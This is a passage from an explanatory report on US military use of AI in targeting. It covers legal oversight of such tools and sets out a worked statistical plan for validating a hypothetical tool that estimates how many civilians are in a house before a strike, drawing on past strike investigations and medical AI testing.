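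According to Hudson, the ICRC has recommended reviews after attacks, and retesting or suspending systems when doubts arise about their reliability, safety or legality. These steps would use evidence from real operations, but that evidence might arrive only after someone had died. Hudson proposes a stricter "civilian stop rule" for the United States, under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to the system's suspension in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and a public explanation. The rule would work only if investigators looked for civilian harm after strikes that seemed successful.

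### Are existing law and command responsibility enough?

Hegseth has answered concerns about AI in targeting by saying that existing law already governs it. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," he told the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to CNN. Pentagon spokesmen have also repeatedly said that the military's AI complies with the law.

One serious argument for this position is that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply whatever tool a commander uses, and a commander cannot transfer responsibility to a program. Another is that detailed rules may become obsolete as software improves. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports congressional oversight, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be to loosen restrictions quickly enough. A rule written for a poor detector could delay the use of a better detector that would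 spare civilians.

But an officer who has never seen an error rate cannot judge how much to trust an estimate, however clearly the law assigns responsibility. At Minab, the law was in force and Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, yet the record was wrong. Lawyers can also struggle to hold a commander responsible for relying on software that the military issued and approved, unless someone documented its limits.

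Existing law would be closer to sufficient if armies treated testing as part of the duty to take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot excuse skipped checks by citing time pressure that its own fast targeting methods created. By the same reasoning, an army that has had years to measure a system's errors should not be able to reasonably claim on the day of a strike that it had no time to test.

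### What a reviewer can demand

A commander can refuse to rely on a system until its supporters have answered basic questions, and a military lawyer can advise the commander to do so. Neither needs a new law to ask for:

- the legal review, if there was one, and any limits it placed on the system's use
- whether the Pentagon treats the software as part of a weapon under Directive 3000.09, and which edition it applied
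- the test results for this kind of target and place, with the date and the version tested
- any changes since then, such as a new language model or a new source of data
- how often users rejected the system's advice, and how often they were right to do so

Several of these questions may be unanswerable because nobody has the information. A commander would then know that the recommendation needs support from other evidence.

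People outside the chain of command have less power. Members of Congress can request briefings and make funding depend on the answers. Journalists can sue for records, as NPR did over the Barisha strike, but may wait years and receive only part of them.

Much of the new American policy will also stay out of public view. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI, to be published only "where appropriate". Secrecy can be justified for details that would help an enemy deceive a system, such as the camouflage that defeats a detector, but it is harder to justify for the number of strikes in a test or the share of occupied houses that a model marked as empty.

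Before the compromise bill, the rules let American forces use a separate advisory program without publishing its error rate or showing that it had been tested in conditions like those of the strike. The rules also made target vetting optional.

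## A worked validation plan for one strike predictor

No existing rule sets a pass mark for software that only advises on strikes, so an army would have to choose its own. The plan below is one proposal. It combines methods that hospitals and statisticians already use, and applies them to a hypothetical tool that estimates, 20 minutes before a strike, how many civilians are in a house. All figures for the tool and its houses are invented. The plan has five stages:

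1. Define what the tool must predict and what counts as a miss.
2. Test it on past cases that its engineers did not use for training.
3. Run it beside human analysts without letting its output influence decisions.
4. Let commanders use it in one narrow setting.
5. Investigate every strike afterwards.

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a medical review, recommends a similar sequence for software that helps doctors choose heart drugs.

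### What counts as a miss

The tool should predict the number of civilians in the house when the weapon hits, which may differ from the number when the crew fires. Azmat Khan analysed the Pentagon's casualty assessments for a 2021 New York Times article, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. In more than half of the cases the military accepted as credible, one or two civilians had entered the target area after the crew fired.

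For each house, the tool gives a best estimate of the civilians inside and an upper limit, such as "2, and no more than 5". A prediction is a miss if the house has more civilians than the upper limit. Testers should count everyone inside as a civilian unless there is good evidence otherwise, in line with the legal presumption. They should also record how far the limits exceed the true numbers, because a tool that gave every house a limit of 50 would almost never miss but would be useless.

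This definition covers only the people inside the house. Khan describes a 2015 night attack on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. Planners changed their choice of munitions until their model predicted no civilian deaths, because the Dutch air force, which dropped the bombs, would not accept any other prediction. The factory's explosives blew up and killed as many as 70 people, many of them from displaced families living in abandoned buildings nearby. The planners could have counted everyone inside the factory correctly and still not have known about these families.

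Trying a smaller bomb is a proper precaution, but a team that reruns a model until it gets an acceptable number may be choosing an estimate that is acceptable only because the model erred. The tool should therefore log every run, and testers should check whether estimates reached after several runs were less accurate.

### Past cases

Testers start with houses where they know who the occupants were, and withhold the data on some of them from the engineers. They withhold whole districts and the most recent weeks rather than houses chosen at random, because the tool may have trained on the house next door on the same night, which would make a random test too easy.

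A model that does well on past cases may do worse on new ones. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that examined ultrasound images of infants' kidneys to predict which children would need surgery for a blockage. The researchers measured the chance that the model would rank a randomly chosen blocked kidney above a healthy one. The chance was 90 per cent on a random fifth of the original data, but 50 per cent on new patients, which is no better than guessing. The model classified every kidney in the new group as blocked.

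The new patients were younger, but the model did badly mainly because the file format had changed. The engineers had trained it on JPEG images, and the new ones were PNG files. Converting them to JPEG raised the score to 85 per cent. After retraining, the model scored 91 per cent on a further group of patients. A strike tool could fail just as badly if a phone network changed how it recorded signals.

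### Running beside the analysts

Kwong and colleagues found the problem in a silent trial, in which a model makes predictions about current patients but the doctors treating them do not see its output. In a silent trial of the strike tool, the software and the analysts would separately estimate who was in the same houses at the same time. A third team, which had seen neither estimate, would find out who was inside. Testers would also record how long the tool took, which data were missing, and how often a house was of a kind they had not tested.

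Most of these houses should be ones that nobody plans to attack, so that testers can watch people come and go, or knock on the door if the area is safe. If commanders are about to bomb a house that the analysts think is empty and the tool detects a family inside, it would be indefensible to keep quiet for the sake of the experiment. An officer outside the targeting team should therefore see both the tool's and the analysts' estimates and have the power to stop the attack.

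Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review of silent trials found huge variation in methods and a lack of clear guidelines, so the army has no settled medical standard to copy. The army should write down its method and pass mark before the trial begins, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

The trial would also test the analysts. Suppose they miss in 36 of 300 houses, or 12 per cent, and the tool misses in 9, or 3 per cent. The tool would fail a 1 per cent standard, but it would miss only a quarter as often as the analysts it was meant to help, so a commander could reasonably use it as a second opinion.

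### A limited first use

At first, commanders might use the tool only for detached houses in daylight, and only to raise the analysts' estimate of civilian harm. If the tool's estimate is too high, the army may delay or cancel a lawful attack, but if it is too low, a family may die. Commanders could let the tool lower an estimate once it had passed the full test for that setting.

The army should also freeze the version it tested. Viveros Álvarez (2024) warns in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that an advertised success rate can be deceptive because some systems keep learning from changing data. The army should return the tool to silent running after any update that could alter its estimates.

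### Finding out who was inside

Houses that an army has bombed are a biased sample. Suppose every house holds 5 people, and the tool is equally likely to estimate 2 or 8. Its estimates are right on average, but if commanders attack only houses with an estimate of 3 or fewer, every house they hit has an estimate of 2 and contains 5 people. Testers therefore need to check a random sample of houses that nobody attacked to learn how the tool performs in general, and investigate every strike to learn how it performs when commanders act on it.

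Investigating strikes from the air is not enough. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Khan and Gopal visited the site of every airstrike they could identify in three areas of northern Iraq that Islamic State had held, 103 in all. Air Force analysts matched 30 of these to strikes that the coalition had logged within 50 metres of the site. Six of the 30, or one in five, had killed civilians, whereas the coalition's figures implied one in 157. The sample is small, but even allowing for chance, the rate in such places was probably at least 8 per cent, about 12 times the official rate.

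The log was also incomplete, so any investigation that relied on it alone would miss strikes. The nearest entry to one bombed bridge was a strike on a truck 150 metres away, although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the bridge. A spokesman explained that the log included only one of several strikes carried out within an hour.

Khan's later article on the Pulitzer Prizes page shows how a wrong forecast can be recorded as correct. In January 2017 the coalition bombed a house in east Mosul, expecting no civilian casualties. Sixteen civilians died. The military reviewed 82 seconds of video, saw no dead civilians and dismissed the report of civilian deaths. It acknowledged the deaths only in 2020. Of the 1,311 assessments the Times obtained, only one involved a visit to the site and two involved interviews with witnesses or survivors.

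Investigators would visit the site of each strike or speak to people who knew the household. They would ask about survivors as well as the dead, because a house where nobody died may still have been full. If they could not reach every site, they would choose at random from all the strikes, including those nobody had complained about.

They can estimate how many deaths they have missed by comparing separate lists, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose hospital records name 40 people who died in a district, interviews name 30, and 20 names are on both lists. The interviews found half of the people on the hospital list. If they also found half of all the dead, the total is 60, and the two lists, which together contain 50 names, missed 10 deaths. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* cites a study that applied this method to lists of the dead in Gaza. The estimate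 will be too low if families who reach a hospital are also easier to interview.

### How many houses are enough?

Suppose the army wants to show that the tool misses in fewer than 1 per cent of houses. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. That chance falls below 5 per cent at 299 trials. The general shortcut is the "rule of three":

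*95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a miss*

A single miss raises the requirement considerably.

| Misses in the test | Houses needed to show a rate below 1% | Houses needed to show a rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 |

Testers must choose the number of houses in advance. If they planned to stop at 299 after no misses, but to continue to 473 after one miss, a tool with a miss rate of exactly 1 per cent would have two ways to pass, and its chance of passing would rise from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

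To pass reliably, a tool needs a true miss rate well below the standard. If its true miss rate is 0.5 per cent, it has a 22 per cent chance of assessing 299 houses without a miss. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent.

These figures assume that the trials are independent. Testers who check 30 houses on each of ten nights have 300 results, but if one broken phone tower could spoil all of a night's estimates, they may have little more than ten independent trials. Ten trials without a miss show only that the miss rate is probably below 26 per cent.

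The army also needs about 300 clean trials for each setting where people's behaviour or the quality of the data could be different. Such settings probably include day and night, flats and detached houses, and the weeks before and after an evacuation order. Suppose the tool has no misses in 1,200 houses, only 20 of which are shared shelters. The upper bound on its miss rate is 0.25 per cent for the whole test but about 14 per cent for the shelters. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug researchers, who face the same issue, calculate separate bounds by age and sex.

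Undetected misses weaken the result too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no cases of harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If investigators would notice only half of the tool's misses, they need about 600 trials with no detected misses. If they would notice one in ten, as in the earlier example of the military's strike records, they need about 3,000.

A tool that passed the test could still make many errors. If an army used it for 13,000 strikes on houses, a 1 per cent miss rate would mean 130 houses with more civilians than the upper limit.

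### Testing probabilities and setting the upper limit

If the tool also gives the probability that a house is empty, testers can check its calibration by collecting the houses it rated about 90 per cent likely to be empty. If there are 200, about 180 should be empty, though the number would usually vary between 172 and 188 by chance. If only 150 are empty, the tool is overconfident, and there are people in 50 of the houses rather than the 20 its forecasts implied. Testers should repeat this for other probabilities and for each setting.

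The upper limit comes from the tool's past errors. Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain a standard way to build such a limit, called split conformal prediction. Applied to this tool, it has four steps:

1. Take 99 houses that the engineers did not use for training.
2. For each one, subtract the tool's estimate from the true number of civilians.
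3. Rank the results from lowest to highest and take the 95th.
4. Add that number to the tool's estimate for each new house.

If the 95th error is 4, a house with an estimate of 2 gets an upper limit of 6. The method works because the error for a new house is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so that error has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th. This holds whether the tool is simple or complex, but only if the new house comes from the same mix of cases as the 99. Testers need different houses for the 300-trial test.

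A 99 per cent limit requires at least 99 houses, and with exactly 99 it depends entirely on the worst error. With fewer, the formula gives an infinite limit, so the data cannot support a limit at that level of confidence.

Testers can calculate a separate limit for each kind of house. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) proves that these limits stay valid when the mix of groups changes, provided the pattern of errors within each group stays the same. For example, an army could start attacking more houses at night without invalidating the night-time limit. But if an evacuation order made families gather in fewer houses, the pattern of errors at night could change and immediately invalidate that limit.

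### Why the average cannot guarantee one house

An upper limit that works for 95 per cent of houses can fail for every house of one kind. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 houses shelter several families each, and that the limit is too low for all 50 but high enough for the other 950. The tool meets its promised 95 per cent, but a commander assessing any of those 50 houses gets a limit that is too low. The Gaza phone model had a similar weakness, since its total for a block could be correct even if its figure for every house was wrong.

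A commander would prefer a guarantee that, given everything recorded about a particular house, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the limit is high enough. Earlier statisticians had proved that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind from a finite number of cases without further assumptions. If the records are so detailed that no two houses are exactly alike, data about other houses can't rule out that this one is an exception, unless we assume that similar houses hold similar numbers of people. Without such an assumption, the only safe interval would be infinitely wide on average, which in practice means a range from zero to as many people as the house could hold.

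Foygel Barber and colleagues examined a weaker guarantee, in which the limit must work for at least 95 per cent of houses in every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of the total. A crude way to achieve this is to make the limit work for 99.5 per cent of all houses. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5 per cent of it. The main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better, and the resulting intervals are usually much too wide. To protect every group as small as one in a hundred, the limit would have to work for 99.95 per cent of houses, and the method above would need at least 1,999 houses to calculate it.

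Testers can do better if they choose a modest number of groups in advance, such as flats at night, and collect enough data for each. But the guarantee then holds only on average across flats at night, and the family in a particular flat may still be unusual.

They can also assume that occupancy changes smoothly with the recorded characteristics of a house. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly the error then shrinks with more data. With a moderate degree of smoothness, halving the error takes roughly 8 times as many houses if there is one characteristic and roughly 4,000 times as many if there are ten. The assumption may also be false, because two houses may have the same floor area and phone activity when only one has a cellar where the neighbours hide.

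Testers can at least look for groups of houses where the limit fails too often. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict where the misses will occur (*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, 2025). If it predicts misses better than a constant guess of 5 per cent on houses it was not trained on, the misses follow a pattern. For example, they may be more common where the electricity is off, and those houses would then need their own limit. If the second model does no better than the constant guess, there may still be a pattern that it was too weak to detect.

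Watching the house is another way to avoid the problem, because an observer who has counted everyone going in and out has new information about that house and does not have to assume that it resembles others.

### Checking a single strike

Before a commander relies on the tool for a particular house, it should pass four checks:

1. **Age and origin of each input.** The team must know when and how someone obtained each piece of data. To set the maximum ages, testers can rerun past cases with the data delayed by 10, 30 and 60 minutes and see when the misses increase.
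2. **Direct observation of this building.** Someone must have watched every entrance for long enough to know who is inside.
3. **Similarity to tested cases.** The house must belong to a group that has passed the full test, and nothing important may have changed since.
4. **Effect on the decision.** The commander's decision must be the same for every number between zero and the upper limit.

If any check fails, the tool should display "no estimate" and the reason, because a user could take a blank or a zero to mean that the house is empty.

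Observation has to start early enough to catch civilians arriving. Khan found that analysts sometimes relied on scans as short as 11 seconds. In July 2016, US forces bombed houses on the edge of Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, shortly before 3 a.m. Survivors said that some 200 villagers had walked to four houses every night for a month to escape the fighting. The Times found that more than 120 had died. A drone watching since dusk could have seen the villagers arrive, but one that arrived at 2:30 a.m. would have seen four quiet houses. Lewis and Ilachinski proposed alerts for new arrivals, which could help a crew watching for that long.

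For the fourth check, the commander should record the largest number of civilian deaths that the military advantage could justify, and should do so before seeing the tool's estimate. Otherwise the estimate might influence the limit. Even when expected deaths are below the limit, the commander must still avoid any that can feasibly be avoided.

### One pass and one failure

House A is a detached house where an armed group stores rifles. House B is the home of a junior fighter, in a district that many people have fled. The tool uses a 99 per cent upper limit.

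| | House A, 2 p.m. | House B, 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's output | 0, no more than 1 | 2, no more than 5 |
| Inputs | Phone data 5 minutes old; list of four residents, confirmed last week | Phone data 3 hours old because a tower failed; list of residents 14 months old |
| Observation | Both doors watched since dusk the day before; four people left at 7 a.m. and nobody has entered | 40 seconds of video showing the roof |
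| Tested houses of this kind | 320, with no misses | 40, with one miss |
| Most deaths the commander could justify | 2 | 3 |
| Result | Pass | No estimate |

House A passes every check. The 320 clean trials give an upper bound of about 0.9 per cent on the miss rate for houses of this kind, and the observation agrees with the list of residents. The commander would make the same decision whether the house held no civilians or one. The commander may therefore use the estimate, but must still decide whether the attack is lawful and whether another method would carry less risk. The crew must keep watching, and must call off the attack if someone enters and the expected harm becomes excessive.

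House B fails every check, although one failure would have been enough. With one miss in 40 trials, the miss rate for such houses could be as high as 11 per cent. Forty houses are too few to support any 99 per cent limit, so the limit of 5 must come from combining them with other kinds of house. Even if that limit were correct, the commander could justify the attack if two civilians were inside but not if five were.

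The fighter sleeps at home most nights, so the army can wait. Suppose a drone watches the doors from dusk the next day and nine civilians go in. The commander now knows, without relying on the tool, that the attack would be excessive. If the tool still gives an upper limit of 5 that night, testers should record a miss even though nobody attacked the house.

### What it costs, and what to do when time runs out

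If it takes four hours of staff time to establish who was in one house, 299 houses take about 1,200 hours. Ten people could do this in three 40-hour weeks, and four settings would take them 12 weeks. That is feasible before a planned campaign, but there may not be enough time before a sudden war.

Some settings may be impossible to test in time, particularly enemy-held territory. Khan and Gopal visited their sites after Islamic State had lost control of them, too late to help with earlier strikes there. An army can begin by testing the tool in similar towns it can reach, but if it cannot show that they are similar enough, the tool should make no predictions for enemy territory.

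For each strike, software could check the age of the inputs and find comparable cases in under a minute. An officer might need another five minutes to read the results and apply the fourth check, leaving 14 of the 20 minutes. Observation takes far longer. House A took about 20 hours of continuous surveillance, so ten drones could cover about 12 such houses a day. Khan reports that the coalition had too few surveillance drones during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa. An army that wanted to bomb hundreds of houses a day would have to find more drones, wait longer or attack fewer houses.

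If the checks are not finished when time runs out, the right response depends on what would happen if the army waited:

- If the target will still be there tomorrow, the commander should postpone the attack.
- If the target may escape but threatens nobody immediately, the team should use a cautious figure, such as the number of listed residents plus anyone seen entering. If tested houses of that kind often held more, the figure should be higher. If the harm would be excessive at that figure, the commander should let the target go.
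- If people will die unless the army acts at once, the commander has to decide on whatever evidence exists, after considering options such as a smaller weapon or moving troops out of danger. The record should state that there was no validated estimate, and investigators should give the strike priority.

Abstention can make a tool look better than it is. Suppose it gives estimates for 600 of 1,000 houses and misses in 3, a rate of 0.5 per cent. It abstains on the other 400, but commanders attack 100 of those anyway, and their rough guesses of the number of civilians inside are too low in 20 houses. The miss rate excludes those 20 houses, so the army should publish the number of abstentions and what commanders did after each one alongside the miss rate.

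Officers under pressure might also stop running the tool to avoid a "no estimate" result. To prevent this, the rules should treat a strike without the tool like an abstention. A commander who goes ahead would have to use the cautious figure or record the emergency.
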